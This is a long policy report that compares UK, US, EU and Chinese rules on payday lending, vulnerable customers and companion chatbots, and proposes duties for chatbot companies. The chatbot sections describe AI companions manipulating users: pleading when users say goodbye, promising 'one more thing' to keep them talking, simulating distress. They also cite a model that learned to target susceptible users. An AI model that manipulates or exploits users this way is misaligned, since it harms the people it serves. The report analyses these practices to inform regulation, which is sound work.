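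A lender must take reasonable steps to work out the customer's income and essential spending, including any foreseeable fall in income. It may skip this when the customer can obviously afford the loan. It may use statistics on what similar households spend, but it should not generally rely on the customer's word alone for income. The check should be more thorough for a large or expensive loan.

Priya, a hypothetical borrower, takes home £1,500 a month and spends £1,350 on rent, food, bills and existing debts. She wants a payday loan, with £248 to repay at the end of the month. She repaid her last three loans on time, so a model that only predicts repayment would approve her. But repaying £248 would leave her £98 short of her essential costs, so she would have to skip a bill or borrow again. This shortfall means she fails the affordability test, but it also makes her attractive to the lender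 because she may need another loan.

In *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017), the FCA calls credit risk a "lender-focused" test and affordability a "borrower-focused" one. The two tests usually give the same result, because a lender goes out of business if too few people repay. The affordability rules exist mainly for loans that are profitable for the lender but unaffordable for the borrower. The FCA did not expect to eliminate these loans, since some borrowers lose their jobs after taking one out, and a lender that refused everyone who might struggle would turn away many who could have paid comfortably.

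It also chose to judge lenders by results rather than prescribe which documents they should ask for. That allows cheap automated checks, but also poor ones. The Office of Fair Trading had found an enormous gap between lenders' policies and their practice. Of the lenders that answered its questionnaire, 74% said they checked affordability for every new customer, but only six of the 50 it inspected could produce evidence that they had looked at disposable income. Inspectors watched loan officers approve people whose bank statements showed payments to other payday lenders.

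Lending standards rose after the FCA took over regulation, though not at every lender. Citizens Advice's *Payday loans after the cap* found that borrowers who said they had not had an affordability check were nearly twice as likely to have trouble repaying as those who remembered one. People in difficulty may be more inclined to say they were not checked, so the check may not explain the whole difference. StepChange's *The impact of the FCA rules on the payday loan industry* reported that a third of the debt charity's clients with payday loans had at least three, which a careful lender would probably not have allowed.

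### Wonga's unpaid compensation

In 2014, the FCA asked Wonga how often it lent to the same people repeatedly. The answers suggested that the company was not properly checking whether customers could keep up their repayments. Under an agreement described in the FCA's *Wonga to make major changes to affordability criteria*, Wonga wrote off the debts of about 330,000 customers who were more than 30 days behind. About 45,000 others, who were less far behind, had to repay only what they had borrowed.

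That did not help people who had struggled but repaid their loans. They could complain that Wonga should never have lent to them, and claims companies encouraged many to do so. According to City AM's *Wonga goes under*, each complaint that reached the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial companies, cost Wonga £550. In August 2018, Wonga raised £10 million from its investors, enough to cover the charge for about 18,000 complaints. News of the fundraising led to more complaints, and the company collapsed the same month.

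Wonga's administrators had to decide which loans had been unaffordable. According to the debt advice site Debt Camel, they used an automated tool that compared each loan with the customer's income, looked at how often the customer had borrowed without a significant gap, and searched for signs of hardship such as missed payments. Wonga could have applied much the same test before lending, at least to returning customers.

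Wonga's administrators accepted 401,202 claims. They had £23.1 million to pay agreed claims of £535.6 million, so people received 4.3% of what they were owed, according to interactive investor's *Mis-sold Wonga customers will only get 4.3p back for every £1*. For *Wonga compensation 'an insult' to borrowers*, BBC News interviewed Jo, from Basingstoke, who had borrowed from Wonga almost every month after she and her partner lost their full-time jobs. She was told to expect £8 of the £208 she was due.

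Britain's compensation scheme for customers of failed financial companies does not cover payday loans. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the FCA, opposed extending it. In a letter quoted in BBC News' *Wonga causing damage 'from beyond the grave'*, he argued that the cost would be disproportionate because these lenders, unlike savings providers, do not hold customers' money. The distinction is fair, but it leaves a gap in the affordability rules, because complaints made unaffordable lending expensive for Wonga only years after the loans, when it could no longer pay.

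### American repeal and new European rules

The United States adopted a similar duty but repealed it before lenders had to comply. A 2017 CFPB rule, summarized in the agency's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans*, made it an unfair and abusive practice to offer a short-term loan without reasonably determining that the borrower could repay it. Lenders would also have had to verify incomes and report their loans to shared information systems, according to LexBlog. Those reports could have revealed a borrower with six loans from six companies.

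Under new leadership, the CFPB postponed the compliance date to November 19, 2020, and the repeal took effect a month earlier, on October 20. The CFPB said in the Federal Register (2020) that it had re-evaluated the legal and evidentiary basis for the requirements. Reg Report's *Bureau drops ‘ability to repay’ provision from payday lending rule* (2020) explains that the CFPB also wanted to keep small loans available to people who needed them, including during the pandemic. The CFPB noted that many states already limited interest rates or restricted these loans in other ways.

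The argument that strict affordability checks reduce access to credit has some merit. The CFPB found that people repaid 48% of new loans with at most one renewal, and a strict check might have kept some of them from getting a loan they could manage. The argument is much weaker for people on their tenth loan in a row, because the earlier loans had helped create their need for credit.

The repeal left in place limits on how lenders withdraw payments from borrowers' bank accounts. Two days before these limits were due to take effect on March 30, 2025, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them (Moran and Feighery, 2025, *With Just 2 Days to Spare, CFPB Provides Enforcement Reprieve on Payday*). In July 2026, the agency confirmed plans to reconsider the limits too (National Law Review, 2026, *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending*).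 For now, an American borrower's protection depends largely on the state they live in.

The European Union, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Member states must apply its second Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, from November 20, 2026. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt, and may lend only if the assessment indicates that the customer is likely to make the repayments. The directive also covers loans under €200 and many "buy now, pay later" deals, which the previous directive left out. It requires member states to have measures against excessive charges, such as caps on interest or total cost.

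The directive also limits the information European lenders may use to assess whether a customer can afford a loan. Lenders can consider income, spending and other financial circumstances, but not health data or anything taken from social networks, such as a customer's posts about a divorce. The rules are only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

### What the price cap changed

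A price cap protects borrowers even when a lender's checks are poor. Parliament ordered the FCA to introduce one for high-cost short-term credit, which includes payday loans, and it took effect on January 2, 2015. The cap limits interest and fees to 0.8% of the sum borrowed per day, default fees to £15, and total charges to the amount borrowed.

On a £200 loan, 0.8% is £1.60 a day, or £48 over 30 days. If the borrower does not repay, interest can continue at the same rate, but the charges stop at £200, so the borrower never owes more than £400 in total. The table compares this with two earlier prices, the Office of Fair Trading's average, assuming the borrower pays the same charge for each further month, and 4% a day, which the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit* gives as the top rate before the cap. The figures exclude default fees and interest charged on interest.

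| £200 loan repaid after | Average price, 2011–12 | At 4% a day | Most allowed since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | £50 | £240 | £48 |
| 90 days | £150 | £720 | £144 |
| 150 days | £250 | £1,200 | £200 |

The cap saved £2 for someone who paid the average price and repaid on time. Prices may have risen before the cap, since a sample of lenders charged an average of 1.3% a day in 2013, or £78 on this loan. But the cap matters most to people who paid very high rates or stayed in debt for months. The FCA also limited rollovers to two, so lenders can no longer collect the fee indefinitely.

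The cap also changes which customers are profitable to lend to. At 4% a day, a borrower who repays a £200 loan after 30 days pays £440. Ignoring running costs and late payments, the lender breaks even if 46% of borrowers repay. At the capped price of £248, it needs 81%, so careless lending loses money even if nobody inspects the lender's affordability checks.

The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the results after two years. The cost of a typical loan had fallen from over £100 to around £60, saving 760,000 borrowers about £150 million a year. Default rates in 2016 were about a third of their 2014 level, according to an FCA summary (2017). Lenders had once made around half of their revenue from late payment and default, but that share had fallen to 20–25%, according to responses to the review.

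Debt charities saw fewer people with payday loans. The share of StepChange clients who had one fell from 23.4% in 2013 to 16.3% in 2016, and Citizens Advice reported a 60% drop in cases since 2014. But the number of people taking out payday loans also fell by 55%, from 1.7 million in 2013 to 760,000 in 2016. Fewer people were getting into trouble, but the default rate is better evidence than the charities' figures of whether a given borrower was much safer.

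The FCA did not try to separate the effect of the cap from that of its other rules, such as the limit on rollovers and tougher affordability checks. It also found that in late 2014, first-time borrowers were 6% to 8% more likely to suffer a setback, such as a missed payment on another debt, than their credit history predicted. The extra risk was the same after the cap, so the FCA concluded that the price of the loan was probably not the main cause. For someone like Priya, the £48 is a smaller problem than having to repay the £200.

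Lenders adapted by offering more loans that people repay in installments over several months. Someone who borrows £200 and repays £50 of it a month for four months, plus interest at the maximum rate on the remaining balance, pays £98 in the first month and £62 in the last. This is far easier to manage than a single payment of £248 after one month, but the interest comes to £120 instead of £48. The FCA found that more borrowers now missed a single payment and then caught up, but it was not concerned by this.

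### People whom lenders turned away

The main objection to both price caps and affordability checks is that they cut some people off from credit they need. The FCA expected some people to lose access, and judged that they would be better off. For its review, it surveyed 1,800 people, including many whom lenders had refused. Of those refused, 63% said the refusal was for the best. Sixty percent did not borrow elsewhere, about a quarter turned to friends, family or other informal sources, and 15% took out other formal credit. Only 1% said they had missed a bill as a result.

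*A Modern Credit Revolution*, a Social Market Foundation study commissioned by the Consumer Finance Association, a trade body for lenders, gives a bleaker impression. YouGov surveyed 1,202 borrowers for the study in 2016. Asked what they would have done without their loan, 27% said they would have gone without essentials, and 6% said they would have used an unlicensed lender.

Respondents to the industry survey had received their loans and were imagining life without them, while the FCA's respondents had been refused loans and were describing what they did next. What people did is usually a better guide than what they imagine they would do, but the FCA's figures have weaknesses too. The largest category, the 37% who took no further action, includes people who went without something, and the survey does not show how much that hurt them. People also tend to accept a decision they could not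 change.

Illegal lending is even harder to measure, because its customers are difficult to reach and reluctant to talk. The FCA consulted specialist enforcement teams, social services and community groups, and found no clear sign that the cap was driving people to loan sharks. Borrowing from one could be very expensive. Survey respondents who expected an illegal lender to charge them interest guessed £167 on a £250 loan, over a third more than the roughly £120 that a £200 loan repaid in four installments would cost at the capped rate.

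Lenders complained to the FCA mainly about their own survival. Their revenue in the first half of 2015 was 51% lower than in the previous six months, many were losing money, and those with shops had high fixed costs. Yet only one company asked the FCA to raise the cap. The CCTA (2017), another trade body, mocked the regulator for giving itself "a big regulatory pat on the back" but considered it a victory that the FCA would not tighten the cap or extend it to other kinds of credit.

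The cap has since become almost uncontroversial. When the FCA reviewed it in 2026, consumer groups and the industry broadly supported keeping it, and nobody pressed strongly for a different level. In September, the FCA decided that it did not need to do a full analysis of the data. The industry's support, however, comes from lenders that learned to make money under the cap, because the others have left the market.

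### A bereaved customer at the bank

Price caps and affordability checks deal with one transaction at a time, while the FCA's 2021 *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* covers a financial company's whole relationship with its customers. It describes four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement or redundancy, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as little knowledge of money or poor digital skills. Under the guidance, companies should make sure that vulnerable customers do as well as everyone else.

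The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, gave this aim more force. It requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must also monitor results, including whether some groups of customers do worse than others. The FCA's guidance lists exploiting customers' emotions to create demand for a product as an example of failing to act in good faith.

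Ruth, an invented customer, is 61, and her husband died in March. The bank's obligations begin before she gets in touch. It knows that every week some of its customers will lose a partner, so it should have a simple way to report a death, letters that a grieving person can follow, and suitably trained staff.

Suppose Ruth calls after her husband dies to take his name off their joint account. She mentions that he always dealt with the bills and that she isn't sleeping. A good adviser will notice that, besides being bereaved, she has lost his income, is new to managing money, and is suffering in her health, so all four of the FCA's drivers of vulnerability are present. The adviser should explain which debts are now hers, offer her more time or a specialist colleague, and, if data protection law allows, record her circumstances so that she doesn't have to explain them again.

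In May, she misses a credit card payment. The bank should connect this with the April call and ask what she needs before chasing her for the money. If it treated her as an ordinary late payer, it could hardly say that the distress this caused was unforeseeable.

In June, she applies for a £5,000 loan to cover the funeral and some repairs, at £180 a month. Apart from the missed payment in May, she has repaid everything on time for 20 years, so a model that only predicts repayment might still approve her. But the household's income has fallen from £3,000 a month to £1,700, and her essential costs are £1,600. That leaves £100 a month, which is less than the repayment, so the bank should refuse this loan. The lending rules also say the bank should consider what it knows about a customer's vulnerability when deciding how thorough a check to make. The bank might suggest a smaller loan over a longer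 period, or help her find out whether she can claim a state bereavement payment.

Looking after a vulnerable customer can therefore mean refusing her a loan. But refusing bereaved people in general would leave them worse off than other customers. If Ruth had a good pension and could easily afford the loan, the bank should lend to her, explain the terms clearly, and leave the decision to her. The Consumer Duty does not require companies to protect people from every risk they understand and accept.

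### Customers who never say

Ruth's bank could help her because she told it what had happened, but few customers do this. Some are ashamed, some do not think of themselves as vulnerable, and others suspect that a bank will refuse them credit if it knows about their depression. The bank can assure them that it wants the information to help them, but they cannot easily check how else the bank uses it.

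Companies can look for signs of vulnerability without waiting for customers to tell them. A bank can see when wages stop arriving or when someone starts paying a gambling site at night. But these signs are ambiguous, and many customers would find a call about them intrusive. About half of British adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability under the FCA's definition, so a bank that flagged all of them would learn little about who needed help.

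In March 2025, the FCA published a review of how companies treat vulnerable customers. The review found good practice in many places but weaknesses in how companies monitored results, and the FCA left its 2021 guidance unchanged. Companies can count staff who have completed training, or customers flagged as vulnerable, much more easily than they can find out whether those customers ended up as well off as others.

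When few vulnerable customers tell their bank about their circumstances, even a serious attempt to measure how they fare can mislead. Suppose a bank has 10,000 recently bereaved customers, and 1,500 of them tell it. The bank helps those 1,500 well, and only 5% of them fall into arrears, compared with 20% of the 8,500 who say nothing. If the rate for all customers is 8%, the bank's annual report will show bereaved customers doing better than average, even though nearly 18% of them fall into arrears. A bank that worked harder to find the other 8,500 would at first report much worse results than a rival that made no such effort.

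Customers have few ways to correct this themselves. They can complain to the ombudsman, as Wonga's borrowers did, but they cannot sue for damages solely because a company has breached the Consumer Duty. Someone whose bank failed to notice that she was struggling may never learn that it was supposed to, whereas a borrower can at least see what a loan cost and when it went wrong.

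## Laws and inquiries aimed at chatbots

Ruth's bank has to notice that she is struggling and avoid making things worse. If she spent her evenings with a companion app in California instead, the state's chatbot law would require the app to do little more than tell her she was talking to a machine and refer her to a crisis service if she mentioned suicide. American states' limits on manipulative design mostly protect only children. The European Union and China have broader rules, and US regulators have begun asking how chatbot companies profit from engagement. So far, though, older laws on privacy and liability have produced the clearest results.

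### The engagement rule that California dropped

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, defined as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker sells it, FPF's *The Rest of the West*, a privacy policy group's comparison of three state laws, warns that it may cover general-purpose chatbots too. Customer service bots, most video game characters and simple smart speakers are exempt.

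The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a published protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

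None of this addresses the reasons a company might have for keeping an adult talking, although an earlier draft did. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), that draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging more engagement. Slot machines pay out unpredictably, so the next pull might always be the one that wins. A companion that sends an affectionate picture after three messages one day and 40 the next could keep someone writing in the same way.

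The clause covered adults as well as children, and it would probably have applied to a chatbot that answers a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell the user, the most effective tactic in the farewell study. But the clause was worded so loosely that it could also have applied to a chatbot asking someone with chest pain how long the pain has lasted, since that question encourages a response too.

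The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the clause restricted speech. A US law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means. The foundation doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify such a rule, especially for adults. Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose information, which gives lawmakers a reason to prefer notices to limits on design.

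The clause was still in the bill in early July 2025, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, but was removed by September 4. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but does not explain why the clause was removed. Lawmakers also removed independent audits. In *SB 243* (2025), a letter withdrawing her group's support, Haworth complained that operators could easily avoid "actual knowledge" of a child's age and called the bill little more than "value signaling".

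A smaller change weakened the evidence the law will produce. Under the March draft, companies would have reported how often their chatbots brought up suicide with a user. From July 2027, they must instead report how many crisis referrals they made, along with their protocols. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress, or that the company is good at noticing those who are.

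### Stronger rules for children

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, before California's. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts (text reproduced in Counsel Stack, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2026). They must also remind users of any age, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business association.

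By the middle of 2026, at least eleven states had companion chatbot laws, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The most relevant law is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, and some of its examples closely resemble the farewell study's results. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a child wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from asking a child to buy something to keep the relationship going.

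The promise of one more thing to say, the tactic that looked most profitable in the experiments, fits this list less clearly because the companion need not pretend to be hurt. A court might treat it as discouraging a break or prolonging an emotional relationship, but a company could argue that it is ordinary conversation, so this tactic may be the hardest to prohibit.

Oregon's law, also due to take effect in January, restricts both rewards that prolong a minor's use and output that simulates emotional dependence. It applies when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Washington's restrictions apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. FPF points out that terms such as "excessive praise" are undefined and may cover harmless conversation.

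California went further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes that bill.

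Unless a parent changes the settings, children will be able to use a companion chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications and long-term memory of past conversations will also be off by default, though 16- and 17-year-olds can have memory if the operator adds safeguards. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from giving disproportionate flattery, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or appealing for purchases to maintain the relationship. They must also pay for independent audits. Prosecutors can enforce the law, and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

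These rules affect the commercial motive because a company cannot earn more from a third hour of use if the child has stopped by then. The advertising rules are more permissive. Operators may not use personal information from a chat to target ads at a child, but they may show age-appropriate ads based on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. For example, a lonely 15-year-old who asks about makeup could still see an ad for it.

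| State law | In force | What adults get | Limits on prolonging use | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Repeated AI notices; crisis protocol | None | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice if the chatbot could pass for human; crisis protocol | Break reminders for known minors | Injured users |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Repeated AI notices; crisis protocol | Measures against manipulative engagement techniques, for minors | The state and private plaintiffs, under consumer protection law |
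| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | AI notice if the chatbot could pass for human; crisis protocol | Limits on engagement rewards, for minors | Injured users |
| California, Adam's Law | Main safeguards from July 2027 | Nothing, if the operator checks ages | Daily and hourly limits, and curbs on flattery and purchase appeals, for minors | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

An operator that chooses not to determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, including adults. A company that makes money from long conversations would presumably rather check ages.

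The new law may also leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's requirements for known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, when new California laws normally take effect, but most of its own safeguards start on July 1. Unless another provision applies, the state will not require break reminders for children during those months.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the measure. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Supporting it may have cost OpenAI relatively little, because the company already shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. A similar law for adults would affect far more of its income, so the near-unanimous vote is little evidence of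 whether one could pass.

### Notices for people who already know

Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, has criticized disclosure rules because people who use companion apps already know they are talking to a machine. In his experiments, participants knew that Jessie was a chatbot, and many still stayed. Warnings and labels also did little in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

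A defender of the reminder rules could reply that not everyone remembers that a chatbot is not human. Young children may be confused, and some people in a mental health crisis come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or has chosen them. Washington's law addresses this confusion more directly by requiring measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. A reminder can also interrupt a long session, regardless of its wording, and give the user a moment to think about stopping.

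That second benefit depends on when the reminder appears. In the invented example of a chatbot with a million users, distressed people ended up using it for 60 hours a month. If they used it for the same time each day, that would be two hours, and they would never see a reminder set for three. FPF says California's law does not make clear whether a short pause restarts the three-hour count.

Notices help against deception, but most of the tactics in the farewell study do not depend on deception. A user may feel guilty about leaving her companion chatbot even when she knows it is software.

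### A grieving adult under the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing exploitation itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities and seriously distort people's behavior in a harmful way. The ban applies to companies, including foreign ones, that supply or use such systems in the EU. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

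Three conditions must hold for a system to break this rule:

- It exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior.
- The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

Martin, an invented user, is 52 and lost his wife in the spring. His companion app pleads with him to stay whenever he says goodnight. By autumn, he is spending €300 a month on it, sleeping badly and no longer seeing his friends.

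He would probably fail the first condition. At 52, he is neither a child nor an old man. Disability in EU law means a long-term impairment, which could include a lasting depressive illness but not ordinary grief. That leaves his social situation. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count. But it excludes loneliness and "grievances", apparently meaning grief, as not "specific" because anyone can experience them.

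This rule might protect Martin if his spending put him deep in debt and the app then exploited that debt, but the rule does not stop the app from exploiting the bereavement that led to the debt. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the rule more broadly.

The Commission suggests that a neighboring ban, Article 5(1)(a), may cover such cases. It applies to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the victim need not belong to any particular group. Martin's case would still have to meet the other two conditions, material distortion and significant harm. Material distortion means, roughly, that the system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Pleading that keeps him chatting for an extra hour in the evening might qualify. One lost hour is not significant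 harm, but the guidelines allow for harm that builds up, and months of lost sleep, money and time with other people might be enough.

Both bans cover a system's effects, so a regulator would not have to prove that the company meant to hurt the man. This matters because the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target susceptible users without being told to. The regulator would still have to show that the app caused the harm, which would be difficult because he was already grieving.

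### China's rules on dependence

China regulates human-like AI services for adults as well as children. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the measures took effect on July 15.

China's draft rules of December 2025 would have required services to tell people they were dealing with AI when they logged in, every two hours, and when they showed signs of overdependence, according to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* adds that services would have to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and that emotional companion services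 would have to offer an easy exit and could not use design to trap users. The draft also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social relationships or induce dependence. The final measures may differ in the details.

A ban on certain design goals addresses the commercial motive more directly than anything in the American state laws, and the exit rule would apply to much of what the farewell study found. But a company can easily say that its goal is to comfort people, and the rate at which users return wouldn't show whether that was true. Checking for overdependence also means monitoring private conversations. Alongside its protections, the draft required services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could endanger national security. A system built to detect despair could also detect political discontent, which is a strong reason for other countries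 not to copy the Chinese approach wholesale.

### What the FTC asked about money

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about the link between engagement and income. It did so through orders that let it study an industry without pursuing a particular case, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*.

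The FTC announced the inquiry as a matter of protecting children, but many of its questions cover users of all ages. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave companies 45 days to describe every way they made money from AI companions, or planned to, and any connection they had drawn between that money and measures of use. They also had to provide:

- monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue broken down by source and age group;
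- plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors;
- research on harm or engagement, including A/B tests;
- safety measures they had considered and rejected, with their reasons.

Outsiders lack these records. The order would cover an internal test showing that a clingier companion kept people talking, and a memo rejecting a break reminder because it reduced use.

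In the order, the FTC also asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the time people spend. These reveal more than an average does, but they could still miss a small group. In the invented example, distressed people were only 2% of users, so the 95th percentile would fall among the other users and would not change even if distressed people's use rose by half. The FTC asked for results by age, but not by signs of distress. To detect such a rise, it would have needed the 99th percentile, or a comparison between users who had recently triggered a crisis referral and those who had not.

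The public may not see much of this, because the FTC can publish confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form. Its studies are also slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported on them in September 2024.

A separate FTC investigation could lead to enforcement. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so it seems to be focusing more on whether the products were as safe as the companies said than on how the companies make money. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

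### Replika and Character.AI

Most of the new limits on manipulation have not taken effect, so regulators and families have relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority was the first to act. In February 2023, it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million because the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had no effective way to check their ages.

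Although the authority had worried about fragile people, it fined Luka for how the company handled data. Privacy law let the authority quickly stop a product it considered dangerous, but a company could correct all three faults and still have its companion plead with users to stay.

Character.AI changed more, under pressure from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited his death in its analysis of SB 243. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that California's abandoned clause might have survived the constitutional objection to it.

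In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a commercial sacrifice for a company popular with teenagers, and it came before Washington, Oregon or California had passed their rules on manipulating minors. Lawsuits and bad publicity can evidently change a product faster than legislation. But adults kept access to the same companions, and few of them have parents who would sue on their behalf.

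In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury would examine how Character.AI had decided what its characters should say to a boy who wanted to leave.

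## Which duties could bind AI providers

British gambling and lending regulators have spent years restraining companies that can profit from customers in trouble, and several of their tools could work for chatbots. The most promising ones don't require the company to know who is in distress, which a chatbot company cannot reliably find out.

### Distress has no credit file

A lender can look up a customer's missed payments, which other companies recorded at the time in a standard form, and the customer can challenge mistakes. Nobody keeps such a record of grief or loneliness, so a chatbot company has to infer them from what people write. Someone who asks about lethal doses may be planning suicide, training as a nurse or writing a novel. A person may also become vulnerable after starting to use the chatbot, a problem that *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* discusses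 as "emergent vulnerabilities".

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in crisis in a given week. That rate matches OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 1,350 people in crisis and misses 150, but it also flags 9,985 people who are not. About one in eight of its 11,335 flags is correct.

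The detector's accuracy is hypothetical, but Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that OpenAI itself considers reliable detection a bottleneck in its safeguards. Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags far more than catching more cases would. If the detector found all 1,500 people but still flagged 1% of the rest, only 13% of its flags would be right. If it still found 1,350 but flagged only 0.1% of the rest, 57% would be right.

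A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would confirm the flags on 1,215 of the people in crisis and about 100 of the others, so 92% of the remaining flags would be right. But two systems that read the same chapter of a crime novel will probably make the same mistake. Asking the user is more likely to provide new information.

False alarms also build up over time. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag about 41% of users at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as nurses and novelists. A flag should expire within days or weeks, since the distress it is meant to detect can pass.

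### What a doubtful flag can justify

When only one flag in eight is correct, a company should limit itself to actions that do little harm to the seven people flagged by mistake. Withholding ads is one such action, since few of them will mind. Flagged users are 1.1% of the total, so if they see as many ads as everyone else, the company gives up 1.1% of its ad income. It can also pause upgrade offers, show a helpline number or switch to a more cautious model, as OpenAI does. Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to let people name a trusted contact. Alerting that person without asking the user first would be harder to justify, because a false alarm could reveal a private conversation.

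Closing accounts fails the test because it would shut out 9,985 people by mistake and cut off 1,350 people in crisis from something they may rely on. Sending the police to every flagged user would be worse. *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a California bill that proposed "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. A brief pause would only annoy the novelist, but someone in despair might experience it as another rejection, so it would need testing before any law required it.

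Human review of flagged conversations is an expensive and intrusive compromise. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 11,335 conversations a week would take about 24 full-time staff. A service with 800 million users would need nearly 19,000, and they would read the private conversations of about eight million people a week who were not in crisis.

### Six duties for chatbot companies

The table turns six tools from gambling and lending into duties for chatbot companies. The "growth team" in the third row is the staff responsible for increasing use and sales.

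| Duty | Signal | Required action | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on heavy use or spending | Hours or spending above a threshold | Show the user the total and ask them to choose a limit | Interruptions for contented heavy users | Misses poor users who spend little, and anyone who uses several apps |
| Ban on inducements | A goodbye, or a distress flag | Give a plain farewell; pause upgrade offers and return prompts | Shorter sessions and fewer sales | Companies find subtler ways to keep people |
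| Wall around distress data | Any record or inference of distress | Use it for safety only; keep it from advertising and growth teams | Less precise targeting | Ad systems learn to use substitutes |
| Separate A/B test results | A planned change to the product | Report the effect on flagged users separately | Analysts' time and slower launches | Too few users to show an effect |
| Limits on the product | None needed | Cap spending on extras; remove random rewards | Lost income and less choice for everyone | Companies move the charge elsewhere |
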